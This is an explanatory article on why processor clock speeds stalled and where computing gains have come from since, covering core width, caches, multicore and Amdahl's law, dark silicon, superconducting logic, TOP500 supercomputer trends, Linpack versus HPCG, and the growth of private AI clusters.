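Sources differ on the top clock speed of AMD's newest server chips. AMD's infographic gives "up to 5 GHz", as do the fastest models in the September 2026 price list partly reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD drops an EPYC $15,000, 256-core beast*. In November, CGMagazine's *AMD Just Unveiled A 256-Core Monster With Its New EPYC Venice CPUs* reported 5.3 GHz for a 96-core version. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Venice-X maxes out family at 5.3 GHz* treats that as the maximum for the whole range, although Venice-X, a version with extra cache, ships only in the second half of 2027. Either figure is a real advance for servers, since AMD's server chips reached only 4.1 GHz three generations earlier and 4.4 GHz two generations earlier. It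 also brings them closer to desktop chips, whose clock speeds have not risen.

Neither of the next desktop generations is on sale. Intel teased Nova Lake as "arriving soon" on 1 December 2026 (Roach, 2026, *Intel teases next-gen Nova Lake CPUs as Intel Core Ultra Series 4*). The 5.5 GHz figure comes from a leak that Haslam (2026) reported a week earlier in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*. Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* traces the figure to a document about pre-production samples, which normally have the same clock speeds as the final product. It also points out that 5.5 GHz would be a lower clock speed than that of the 285K, which Intel made on an older process.

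The rumour that AMD's Zen 6 will pass 6 GHz has less support. It rests on one short line from a forum leaker, reported in TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022. The same leaker says AMD has moved Zen 6 to a high-speed version of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Hardwareluxx's *Zen 6 mit TSMC N2X* gives the potential clock-speed gain from that process as about 10%, an increase that took less than five months before 2004.

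### Single-thread speed after 2004

Programs that run on one core kept getting faster, though much more slowly than before. Three analyses measure this using successive versions of the SPEC integer tests, which do little arithmetic on fractions. The textbook *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, sixth edition, 2017) tracks the leading processors. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) collects 5,052 results from 715 processor models and draws a line by eye through the mainstream ones. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (Shape of Code, 2026) fits a regression to all the results for each version of the tests.

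| Analysis | Growth a year before the stall | Growth a year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Patterson | 52% (1986–2003) | 23% (2003–2011), 12% (2011–2015), 3.5% (2015–2018) |
| Preshing | 52% (1996–2004) | 21% (2004–2012) |
| Shape of Code | about 26% (1992 and 1995 tests) | about 14% (2000 and 2007 tests), 10.5% (2017 tests) |

For the years before the stall, Shape of Code finds half as much growth as the other sources, probably because its regression covers every machine submitted, including many that were never among the fastest. It estimates that the average desktop computer of 2025 is over 100 times as fast as the average in 1992, with the first tenfold gain taking ten years and the second taking 20.

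All three find a slowdown, but they differ on whether single-thread growth has nearly ended, as the 3.5% figure for 2015 to 2018 seemed to show. The 10.5% figure for the 2017 tests suggests that those years were a temporary low, when Intel was stuck on one manufacturing process and AMD had only just become competitive again. The later results may be inflated, because the rules of the 2017 tests let some of the work run on several cores. Preshing had the same problem with earlier versions of the tests, where compilers often split programs between cores automatically. He discarded the six test programs that gained most from this and found that keeping them would not have changed his conclusions much.

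A single core is about 16 times as fast in 2026 as in 2004, assuming the textbook's growth rates up to 2018 and 10.5% a year afterwards. This figure is rough because the two sets of rates come from different populations of machines. At the old rate of 52% a year, a core would have become about 10,000 times as fast. A program that can use only one core would therefore run several hundred times faster today if the old rate had continued, but it has still sped up about ten times as much as it would have from clock speed alone.

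### More work in each cycle

Preshing's list of mainstream processors shows how quickly the emphasis moved away from clock speed. Dividing each test score by the clock speed gives a rough measure of work done per cycle:

| Date | Processor | Clock speed | Score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| July 2006 | Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.87 GHz | 11.4 | 6.1 |
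| September 2008 | Core 2 Duo T9600 | 2.8 GHz | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| July 2010 | Core i3-540 | 3.07 GHz | 24.3 | 7.9 |
| June 2011 | Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 10.9 |

The Core 2 Duo of 2006 outperformed the Pentium 4 by 40% at little more than half its clock speed. Much of this improvement came from abandoning the Pentium 4's very long pipeline. Intel could make that gain only once, and later gains required new circuitry.

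One source is width, meaning how many instructions a core can handle at once. A modern core fetches and decodes several instructions at a time and has enough arithmetic units to carry out several per cycle. But an instruction often needs the result of the one before it, so the core holds hundreds of instructions in a waiting area and starts each one as soon as its inputs are ready. It then records the results in the original order, so the reordering doesn't change what the program does. This is called out-of-order execution. AMD's Zen 6 design extends it by splitting the scheduler for integer instructions so that more of them can be in progress at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking*. AMD claims about 27% more instructions per cycle for the version of the core in its 256-core chip, and attributes the gain to wider execution, deeper queues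 and larger caches.

Width is useful only if the core can predict which instructions come next, so accurate branch prediction has become more valuable over time. In a hypothetical program, one instruction in five is a branch, and each wrong prediction wastes 15 cycles. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% reduces the average loss from 0.15 to 0.03 cycles per instruction. If the core otherwise completes one instruction per cycle, the program becomes 12% faster. If it otherwise completes four per cycle, the average time falls from 0.40 to 0.28 cycles per instruction, and the program becomes 43% faster.

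Caches matter most for programs that use a lot of data. Suppose a 5 GHz core completes four instructions per cycle when its data are in the cache, but one instruction in a hundred must wait 80 nanoseconds, or 400 cycles, for main memory. These waits add an average of four cycles per instruction, so each instruction takes 0.85 nanoseconds on average. Doubling the clock speed to 10 GHz reduces this to 0.825 nanoseconds, a gain of only 3%, because the memory is no faster. Keeping the clock at 5 GHz but halving the number of waits with a larger cache reduces it to 0.45 nanoseconds, which makes the program 1.9 times as fast. Real cores hide some of the delay by working on other instructions, so the difference is usually smaller.

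Adding cache can also mean a lower clock speed. AMD says that a chip-design simulation finishes 40% faster on its server chips with stacked cache, which execute about twice as many instructions per cycle. At the same clock speed, doubling the instructions per cycle should halve the run time, so a lower clock speed could explain the smaller gain. AMD did not say which chips it had compared, but in its 2022–2023 generation the version with stacked cache reached only 3.7 GHz, against 4.4 GHz for the ordinary one. Twice the instructions per cycle at 84% of the clock speed would cut the run time by 40%.

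Some of the published evidence overstates the case against clock speed. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) analyses 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and fits this relation:

score = memory bandwidth^0.72 × clock speed^0.2 × a constant for each processor family

The regression predicts a difference of about 22% in the score across the range of clock speeds in the data, from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, and a factor of two across the range of memory bandwidth. The blog concludes that clock speed has almost no effect. This is hard to accept, because a core doing the same work per cycle must finish sooner with shorter cycles unless it is waiting for memory. Two features of the data probably weaken the measured effect. The clock speeds appear to be guaranteed speeds, but a chip running a single program boosts well beyond them. Faster memory also tends to come with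 newer cores and larger caches, so the estimated effect of bandwidth includes some of theirs. The result is good evidence that newer designs beat older ones at the same nominal clock speed, but we can't infer much from it about what a higher clock speed would do.

A comparison over a longer period agrees with Preshing's. Scores in the 2017 SPEC tests are relative to a 2.1 GHz server processor from 2006, and Chips and Cheese, a site that analyses processor designs, finds that current consumer cores are more than ten times as fast. A 5.7 GHz clock explains a factor of 2.7. The remaining factor of almost four comes from more work per cycle, faster memory and better compilers.

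### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Programs that can use many cores have gained the most from new hardware since 2005. Intel's first dual-core desktop chips appeared that year, and AMD's largest server chip of 2026, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores. The highest number of cores on one processor has doubled about every three years. In the rate version of the new SPEC CPU 2026 tests, which runs many copies of a program at once, a server with two of these AMD chips did 93% more work than one with two of their 192-core predecessors. Each chip had a third more cores, so each core also did about 45% more work under full load.

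Running many copies of a program is the easiest case. A single program usually contains steps that have to happen one after another, and Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, drew attention in 1967 to how much these steps cost. If p is the share of the original run time that can be divided among n cores, the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 minutes of that work can be divided evenly among more cores. On 64 cores, those 95 minutes shrink to about 1.5, but the other five remain. The program now takes 6.5 minutes and runs about 15 times as fast, so three quarters of the cores' capacity is wasted. Even with unlimited cores, it could not run more than 20 times as fast.

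| Share that can be divided | 4 cores | 64 cores | 256 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 39 | 72 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 | 60 | 204 | 1,000 |

The law also shows why manufacturers still sell chips with fewer, faster cores. AMD's 64-core EPYC 9586F has a guaranteed clock speed of 3.75 GHz and boosts to 5 GHz, while the 256-core EPYC 9996 has a guaranteed speed of 2.55 GHz and boosts to 4.1 GHz. This comparison assumes that both chips do the same work per cycle, run the sequential part of a program at boost speed and run the rest on all cores at the guaranteed speed. If 90% of the work can be divided, the 64-core chip finishes about 8% sooner. At 95%, the 256-core chip is only 2% faster despite having four times as many cores, and at 99% it is 55% faster. For many programs, clock speed is still worth paying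 for, and programmers can gain more by removing sequential steps than by buying more cores.

Amdahl's formula assumes a problem of fixed size, so it applies when someone wants today's task done sooner. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected that people with bigger machines usually work on bigger problems, and that the part which can be divided often grows while the sequential part stays about the same. If a job spends 5% of its time on sequential steps while running on 64 cores, one core would take about 61 times as long. Both calculations are correct, but Gustafson's applies when someone wants to do a larger task in the same time. This has mostly been the case in training AI models, since developers have used extra hardware for larger models and more data.

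In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2005, Herb Sutter of Microsoft warned programmers that their programs would no longer speed up just because customers bought new computers. He argued that programs would have to do several things at once to benefit from future processors, and he expected this to change how software was written as much as object-oriented programming had in the 1990s.

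Sutter correctly predicted that the new speed would go to programs that use several cores. Games, browsers, databases and video software now use many cores, and so does almost all numerical software. His title exaggerated the loss, however. Sequential programs still speed up on new hardware, though more slowly than before, and one written in 2005 would run perhaps 15 times as fast on a current desktop without any change. Ordinary software also changed less than he expected. Shape of Code suggests that most programs probably still run on a single core, but gives no data. Rewriting a program to use several cores is hard and introduces errors that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order, and for a word processor the gain is rarely worth the effort.

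### The prediction of dark silicon

Adding cores runs into the same power limit as raising the clock speed. Each new generation of manufacturing fits more transistors on a chip, but since voltage stopped falling, the energy each transistor uses has fallen more slowly than its area. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh et al., 2011) combined forecasts for transistors with a model of cores and measurements of parallel programs to estimate how much of a chip of fixed size could be switched on at once within a fixed power budget. It projected that 21% of the chip would have to stay switched off at 22 nanometres, the process then about to arrive, and more than 50% at 8 nanometres. It also projected that programs would become only 7.9 times as fast on average by 2024, compared with 32 times if their speed doubled with each of the five generations covered.

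Today's server chips can run all their cores at once, at reduced speed, instead of leaving half of them switched off. AMD's EPYC 9996, made on a 2-nanometre process, can run all 256 of its cores within its 600-watt limit by slowing them from a boost speed of 4.1 GHz to a guaranteed 2.55 GHz. Running every core at 4.1 GHz would need roughly 970 watts by the power equation if the voltage stayed the same, or 2,500 watts if the voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock speed. Somewhere between a quarter and 60% of the cores could therefore run at top speed together within 600 watts. This is consistent with the constraint that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues described, but the name "dark silicon" suggests that part of the chip is switched off, and designers have instead spread the power shortage over all of it.

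Other parts of modern chips are dark, meaning they sit idle until a program needs them. Processors for phones and laptops contain separate circuits for decoding video, processing photographs and running small AI models. Each circuit can do its one task with a small fraction of the energy a general core would use, so it is a sensible use of transistors that could not all be active at once anyway.

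The forecast of speed is harder to check because manufacturers did not keep size and power fixed. They now assemble a processor from several pieces of silicon, and the largest processors draw more than four times as much power as in 2008. Comparing processors per watt avoids part of the problem. A quad-core Intel Core i7-965 of 2008 ran at 3.2 GHz on 130 watts, giving 12.8 billion core cycles a second, or about 0.1 billion per watt. The EPYC 9996 delivers 1.1 billion per watt, 11 times as many, and does more in each cycle. For work that can be divided perfectly among cores, the forecast was too pessimistic, even allowing for two extra years. For programs with a sequential part, which pulled down the average in the 2011 study, it may have been roughly right.

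### Heat and cost in ordinary products

Clock speed has more or less reached its limit in ordinary products, though the broader answer depends on which kind of limit is meant. Intel's chips have gone from 6.2 GHz to 5.7 GHz and, if the leak is correct, to 5.5 GHz, while AMD's desktop chips have stayed at 5.7 GHz for two generations.

AMD charges more for a faster 96-core server chip, and the faster chip also uses more power. The EPYC 9656 has a guaranteed speed of 3.05 GHz, a power limit of 400 watts and a price of $9,713. The EPYC 9686F has a guaranteed speed of 3.4 GHz, a power limit of 500 watts and a price of $11,434. It costs 18% more and can give off 25% more heat, for an 11% higher guaranteed speed. Its boost speed is also higher, at 5 GHz instead of 3.7, which is its main attraction for programs that depend on a single core.

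The last few hundred megahertz have also made desktop chips less reliable. Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core processors, which include all its models at 6 GHz and above, began to crash for some owners, and in 2024 Intel traced the fault to excessive voltage that was wearing out circuits. It issued updates to limit the voltage and extended the warranty. Part of the cause was an error in the control software, so the crashes do not prove that 6 GHz is unsafe. But high clock speeds need high voltages, which age transistors faster, and the crashes show that little margin was left.

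Clock speeds could well still rise slightly, and AMD's next desktop chip will set a record if it reaches 6.3 or 6.5 GHz. But none of the announced manufacturing processes would bring back growth of 30% a year, or even 10%.

### Records under extreme cooling

Extreme cooling raises the maximum clock speed by about half. In May 2026, the Chinese overclocker "wytiwx" ran an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9,206 MHz, the record for a commercially available processor (Hofer, 2026, *9206 MHz*). He cooled the chip with liquid helium, which boils at minus 269 degrees Celsius, and beat the previous record by 88 MHz.

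Cold carries heat off quickly, lowers the resistance of the wires and sharply cuts leakage, so overclockers can apply voltages that would destroy a chip at room temperature. The resulting speed has little to do with usable computing, however. According to heise online's *Record clock speed*, overclockers choose the best processor out of dozens or hundreds, only one core has to reach the top speed briefly, and the slower cores on this chip were apparently switched off. After a crash, the team usually has to warm the system up, restart it and slowly cool it down again.

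The history of the clock speed record suggests that heat is not the only obstacle. According to the overclocking site SkatterBencher (2024), an AMD chip held the record at about 8.8 GHz for a decade, until a team using liquid nitrogen reached 8,812.85 MHz with a Core i9-13900K in 2022. Within three months the same model had reached 9,008 MHz under liquid helium, according to Intel's *13th Gen Crosses 9 GHz Overclocking Record*. Liquid helium is more than 70 degrees colder than liquid nitrogen, but the gain was only 2%. The record has risen by roughly 5% in about 14 years, although transistors became much smaller in that time. Even with enough cooling, clock speed is limited by the length of the chain of gates in each pipeline stage and the delay in the wires, and neither has improved much.

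### The distance a signal can travel

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it travels 6 centimetres in one clock cycle at 5 GHz. No signal can go further than that in a cycle, and signals on a chip go much less far because their wires are extremely thin and have high resistance. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers insert amplifiers along the wire to keep the delay roughly proportional to length, but these use additional power.

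A signal may take several cycles to cross a large processor, so the chip's width of several centimetres doesn't directly limit its clock speed. Only a single pipeline stage has to fit into one cycle, and a whole core is only a few millimetres wide. Light would cross two millimetres in one cycle at 150 GHz, so the speed of light alone would allow clock speeds more than 20 times as high as today's. Signals in a chip's wires travel more slowly than light, which rules out much of that increase. At the 1,100 GHz implied by the old trend, light would travel about 0.27 millimetres per cycle, far less than the width of a core, and even simple operations would need many cycles just to move their data.

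Distance also sets a minimum on the time a core waits for other parts of the computer. Light takes two thirds of a nanosecond, or more than three cycles at 5 GHz, to travel to a memory chip ten centimetres away and back. But accessing main memory takes about 80 nanoseconds, so here too the speed of light accounts for only a small part of the delay.

### Faster transistors and superconducting logic

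Individual transistors have long been much faster than processors. In November 2001 Intel described an experimental "TeraHertz" transistor, named for the more than a trillion times a second it was expected to switch. In 2014 the American defence company Northrop Grumman demonstrated an amplifier that used indium phosphide transistors and worked at 1,000 GHz.

A processor can't run at the speed of its fastest transistor. A transistor that switches a trillion times a second does so with almost nothing attached to it, whereas each gate in a real circuit has to charge the inputs of several others and the wires between them. The gates in a stage also have to switch one after another within a clock cycle. At 5 GHz a cycle lasts 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a stage with 20 gates in a row leaves ten picoseconds for each. Shortening the stages to the six to eight gate delays that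 Danowitz and colleagues mention would allow a clock two or three times as fast with the same gates, but designers have avoided such short stages since the Pentium 4 because of their drawbacks. Indium phosphide would make each gate faster, but it suits radio and radar circuits with few transistors, and nobody can yet pack billions of them onto a chip as cheaply as in silicon. Logic circuits built from such materials also tend to draw current all the time, whereas a silicon gate uses most of its energy only when it switches.

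Superconducting logic comes closest to getting around the power limit. At a few degrees above absolute zero, metals such as niobium lose electrical resistance. A Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier, can then pass on a magnetic pulse in a few picoseconds, using far less energy than a transistor. In 1999 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York ran a simple superconducting circuit that halves the frequency of its input at 770 GHz. Complete superconducting processors have been much slower, but still much faster than silicon ones. One that a Japanese group presented in 2020 ran at 32 GHz and used 6.5 milliwatts.

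That processor handled only four-bit numbers and is far from a useful computer. Refrigeration at four degrees above absolute zero takes several hundred to a thousand watts of electricity for every watt of heat removed, which cancels most of the energy savings unless the machine is very big. Junctions are far larger than modern transistors, so a chip holds millions of them at most, compared with tens of billions of transistors. No compact superconducting memory exists, and a 32 GHz core would wait thousands of cycles for data from ordinary memory outside the refrigerator. The Japanese design also makes every gate its own pipeline stage, an extreme version of the Pentium 4's approach, so a program with many branches would lose much of the advantage.

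IBM spent more than a decade developing superconducting computers based on Josephson junctions before cancelling the main effort in 1983. One reason was that silicon was improving so fast that it would have nearly caught up by the time the new technology was ready. This is no longer a strong objection where the speed of a single core is concerned, because clock speeds have stalled. It still applies to total computing power, which buyers can increase far more cheaply by adding silicon chips than with any superconducting machine so far.

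## Supercomputers from the Cray-1 to today

Supercomputers turned to parallelism long before desktop processors did, so their history shows how far computing can grow without faster clocks. The Cray-1, which Cray Research first installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1976, ran at 80 MHz and had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, is the fastest machine on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), the main public ranking. Its processors run at 1.55 GHz, about the clock speed of a Pentium 4 at the end of 2000, and TOP500 (2026) gave its peak speed in June as 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

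Peak speed has therefore risen 17-billion-fold, while clock speed has risen only 19-fold. The rest of the increase comes from parallelism, through more cores and more operations per core in each cycle. The Cray-1 had a single vector processor, which could apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. It had separate pipelines for addition and multiplication, so it could finish one of each per cycle. LineShine has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, and dividing its peak speed by its number of cores and its clock speed gives 128 operations per core per cycle.

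| | Cray-1 (1976) | LineShine (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 80 MHz | 1.55 GHz | 19 |
| Operations per core per cycle | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| Cores | 1 | 13,789,440 | 13.8 million |
| **Peak FLOP/s** | **1.6 × 10^8** | **2.7 × 10^18** | **17 billion** |

The two parallel factors multiply to about 880 million. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of machine. El Capitan, the American computer that led the list until June 2026, has a measured speed of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on chips clocked near 2 GHz. It is about 11 billion times faster than the Cray-1, with a factor of 25 from the clock and about 450 million from parallelism. If LineShine ran at the Cray-1's 80 MHz and its speed fell in proportion, it would still reach about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Only 27 machines have a listed speed of 10^17 FLOP/s or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer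 in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

Faster clocks contributed more to the early gains in supercomputer speed than to later ones. Cray's Y-MP of 1988 ran at 167 MHz and had up to eight processors, for a peak of 2.7 billion FLOP/s. That was 17 times the speed of the Cray-1, and the faster clock accounted for a factor of two. Designers then began to use more processors with slower clocks. The machine that topped the first TOP500 list in 1993, the CM-5 from Thinking Machines, had 1,024 processors running at only 32 MHz, less than half the clock speed of the Cray-1. In 2005, when Intel was selling desktop chips at 3.8 GHz, IBM's BlueGene/L led the list with processors at 700 MHz. IBM had chosen slow processors because they use little power, which allowed it to install 131,072 of them.

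This parallelism helps only with work that divides well, because of Amdahl's law. It still depends on Moore's law, since smaller transistors made it affordable to put 304 cores on a processor.

### How the TOP500 list is made

Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim used to open a small annual conference with a count of the world's supercomputers. By the end of the 1980s, the machines on sale differed so much in size that a count meant little. He and his colleague Erich Strohmaier decided to rank the 500 fastest instead. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that they insisted on measured speeds because manufacturers published "outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. The first list came out in 1993, and a new one has followed every June and November.

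To enter, an owner runs a test called Linpack and submits the result. Linpack solves a system of n linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. Nobody counts the operations. The editors use a formula for the standard method of solution:

speed = (⅔ n³ + 2n²) ÷ time taken

A hypothetical run with 20 million equations takes about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, so a machine that finishes it in 40 minutes runs at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly LineShine's score. Owners choose the number of equations, and larger machines can solve larger problems. This is one reason the same test has worked for three decades, during which the leading score has risen 37-million-fold. The editors originally chose Linpack because far more machines had results for it than for any other test.

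Participation in the TOP500 list of supercomputers is voluntary. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Green HPC* that owners measure and report their own results with almost no independent checks, and that some large companies see no benefit in taking part. The list is therefore a good record of what national laboratories and universities own, but an increasingly poor record of the world's fastest machines.

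### Growth before and after 2013

Until 2008, the speeds of the first and last machines on the TOP500 list, and the average speed, all grew by about 91% a year. The 500th machine fell behind this trend from June 2008, and the combined speed of all 500 did so five years later.

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, last and average machine | 1993–2008 | 91% | 13 months |
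| 500th machine | 2008–2015 | 55% | 19 months |
| All 500 combined | November 2014 – November 2026 | 41% | 24 months |
| Leading machine | June 2013 – June 2026 | 38% | 26 months |

The first two rows are the editors' own figures. The third compares the 500 machines' total of 309 × 10^15 FLOP/s in November 2014, from eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*, with 19.57 × 10^18 in November 2026. The total doubled every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law, and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) also finds that growth has followed Moore's law since 2013. If growth had continued at the old rate, the 500 machines would now be about 37 times as fast as they are.

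Benhari and colleagues put the average doubling time of supercomputer performance since 1993 at 1.87 years, which is hard to reconcile with the TOP500 list. The leading machine on the list went from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 1.194 × 10^18 in 2023, doubling about every 15 months.

The end of rising clock speeds is the most obvious explanation for the slowdown, and Strohmaier gave it in a 2019 talk. The Next Platform (2019) reports his argument that the end of Dennard scaling affected two groups of buyers at different times. Companies, which own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, stopped upgrading as soon as new computers offered less extra speed for the money. Government laboratories have fairly steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought bigger machines. This kept the list's total performance growing at the old rate until about 2013, when the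 laboratories could not delay purchases any longer. The slowdown lasted many years beyond the recession that began in 2007, which makes the recession a less plausible cause than it first seemed.

The data in the editors' 2015 paper complicate this story. They looked at new machines without GPUs or other special processors and split the growth between the speed of each processor chip and the number of chips. Speed per chip grew by a constant 45% a year from the mid-1990s to 2014, because manufacturers added cores once the speed of each core had stalled. The number of chips per machine had grown by 29% a year until 2008, and afterwards grew by only 7%. Multiplying the two factors comes close to the growth rates in the table:

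before 2008: 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87

after 2008: 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55

Growth in supercomputer performance slowed because buyers stopped adding chips so quickly, while the chips themselves improved as fast as ever. The clock-speed limit probably still contributed by increasing the power these machines need. When a new chip does more work but exceeds the old heat limit, a machine with more chips needs a larger electricity supply as well as a larger budget. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, notes that the highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to nearly 18 in 2017. An owner who has used all the power available to a building must expand the supply, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere, and each of these slows the growth in performance across the list.

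Owners also keep their machines for longer. The average age of a system on the list was 7.6 months before 2008 and more than 15 months by 2013. The November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, by far the fewest ever, compared with an average of about 190 per list until 2012. Replacing all 500 machines would take 16 months at the earlier rate and more than nine years at the current one.

The combined speed of the list rose by just 4.4% between June and November 2026, and this latest slowdown has a new cause. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the organisers attribute it to AI companies buying up memory and other components, which leaves little for everyone else. One slow half-year is weak evidence of a lasting change, especially as the organisers expect changes at the top of the list when the next generation of large systems is ready.

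### Why Linpack flatters these machines

LineShine reaches 80% of its peak speed on Linpack. On a second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), it reaches 0.8%. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists both results:

| Machine | Linpack (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

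The difference comes from how often a program reuses each number it fetches from memory. When Linpack solves n equations, the operations grow with n³ but the data only with n², so in the run with 20 million equations the machine does about 13 million operations for every number in the problem. It can keep a block of numbers next to the arithmetic units and reuse them many times, so slow memory hardly matters. HPCG imitates simulations of heat, air flow or stress in a structure, where each point interacts only with its neighbours, so each equation has only 27 terms. The machine does one multiplication and one addition with each coefficient before it has to fetch the next, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

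The extra fetching also takes energy. According to the course notes *Dennard scaling*, moving two numbers across a chip now uses more power than doing a simple calculation with them. Delays in the network between processors have also almost stopped shrinking, according to the notes, because network switches are processors too and have reached the same limit on clock speed.

The list's editors have defended Linpack by comparing it with winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific programs on supercomputers. Between 1993 and 2014, the winning programs ran on average at about half the Linpack speed of the leading machine, and rarely at less than a quarter. Their speed grew by 85% a year, compared with 89% for the leading machines. The editors report a correlation of 0.99 between the two series, but this adds little, because any two quantities that grow so steadily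 will correlate almost perfectly. The similar growth rates are better evidence, although prize winners are some of the best-tuned programs.

The editors concluded from this that another test might lower the scores but would hardly change the trend. Since 2020, however, the trend at the top of the list has depended on the test. On HPCG, which reflects how fast a machine runs programs limited by memory, Japan's Fugaku had already scored 16.0 in November 2020. The best HPCG score has risen by only 38% in the six years since, while the best Linpack score has risen fivefold.

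AI is closer to Linpack in this respect, because multiplying large grids of numbers reuses data well. But Linpack is misleading about AI in another way, because it requires 64-bit numbers, which are far longer than AI usually needs. El Capitan reaches 16.7 × 10^18 operations per second on HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that allows lower precision for most of the work. That is more than twice the 7.9 × 10^18 of LineShine, which has no GPUs or other accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. Machines built with AI in mind can gain even more from lower precision. Lux, a new American government machine with over 4,000 AMD GPUs, can do 0.317 × 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits and 20 × 10^18 at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

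### Private AI clusters

Almost none of the largest AI clusters are on the Top500 list. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), companies don't submit their machines because running Linpack takes them and their engineers away from paying work, and because a published score would reveal to competitors how much computing power the company has. Microsoft's Eagle, now seventh, is an exception. China stopped submitting most of its large machines a few years ago, probably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions, so LineShine's appearance was a surprise.

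Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. His claim is plausible. By March 2025 the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 200,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, in a cluster called Colossus. An H100 peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. If Colossus reached half of its peak on Linpack, it would score about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, three times LineShine's score.

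Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as single-campus systems that use AI chips and are at least 1% as fast as the leader at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. They measure speed as peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Leader in 2019 (Summit) | Leader in March 2025 (Colossus) |
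|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit | 2.5 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 | | |
| Power | 2.0 | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | 1.9 | $200 million | $7 billion |

The speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with growth of 1.45 times a year for the leading TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023, a figure they take from Benhari and colleagues. That figure is too low for the whole period but close to the actual rate since 2013. Company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public ones by 1.9. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

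These growth rates are less certain than the ones for the TOP500. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and many of the cost and power figures are estimates. The starting date also affects the results, because several large machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, and including them would probably lower the growth rate. Still, the increase from Summit to Colossus was 57-fold in about six years, far larger than any increase on the TOP500 in the same period.

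The trend has continued since. Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI site in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts in March 2025 would have given about 850 by then, so the largest site was slightly ahead of the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. ITPro reports that Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene are the two largest AI sites in Epoch AI's records in November 2026, with the combined computing power of 2.1 million H100s.

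### The cost in electricity and money

The Cray-1 drew 115 kilowatts and LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, 370 times as much. Peak speed rose 17-billion-fold, so each operation now takes about one 47-millionth of the energy. A machine with LineShine's speed and the Cray-1's efficiency would need roughly 100 times as much power as humanity uses from all sources. Efficiency improved by an average of 42% a year over the 50 years. Pilz and colleagues find that the efficiency of leading AI clusters has improved by 34% a year while their speed has grown by 150% a year, so their power use has doubled annually.

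If these machines ran at full power all year and paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bills would be:

| Machine | Power | Electricity a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 0.115 megawatts | 1 million kWh | $80,000 |
| El Capitan | 29.7 megawatts | 260 million kWh | $21 million |
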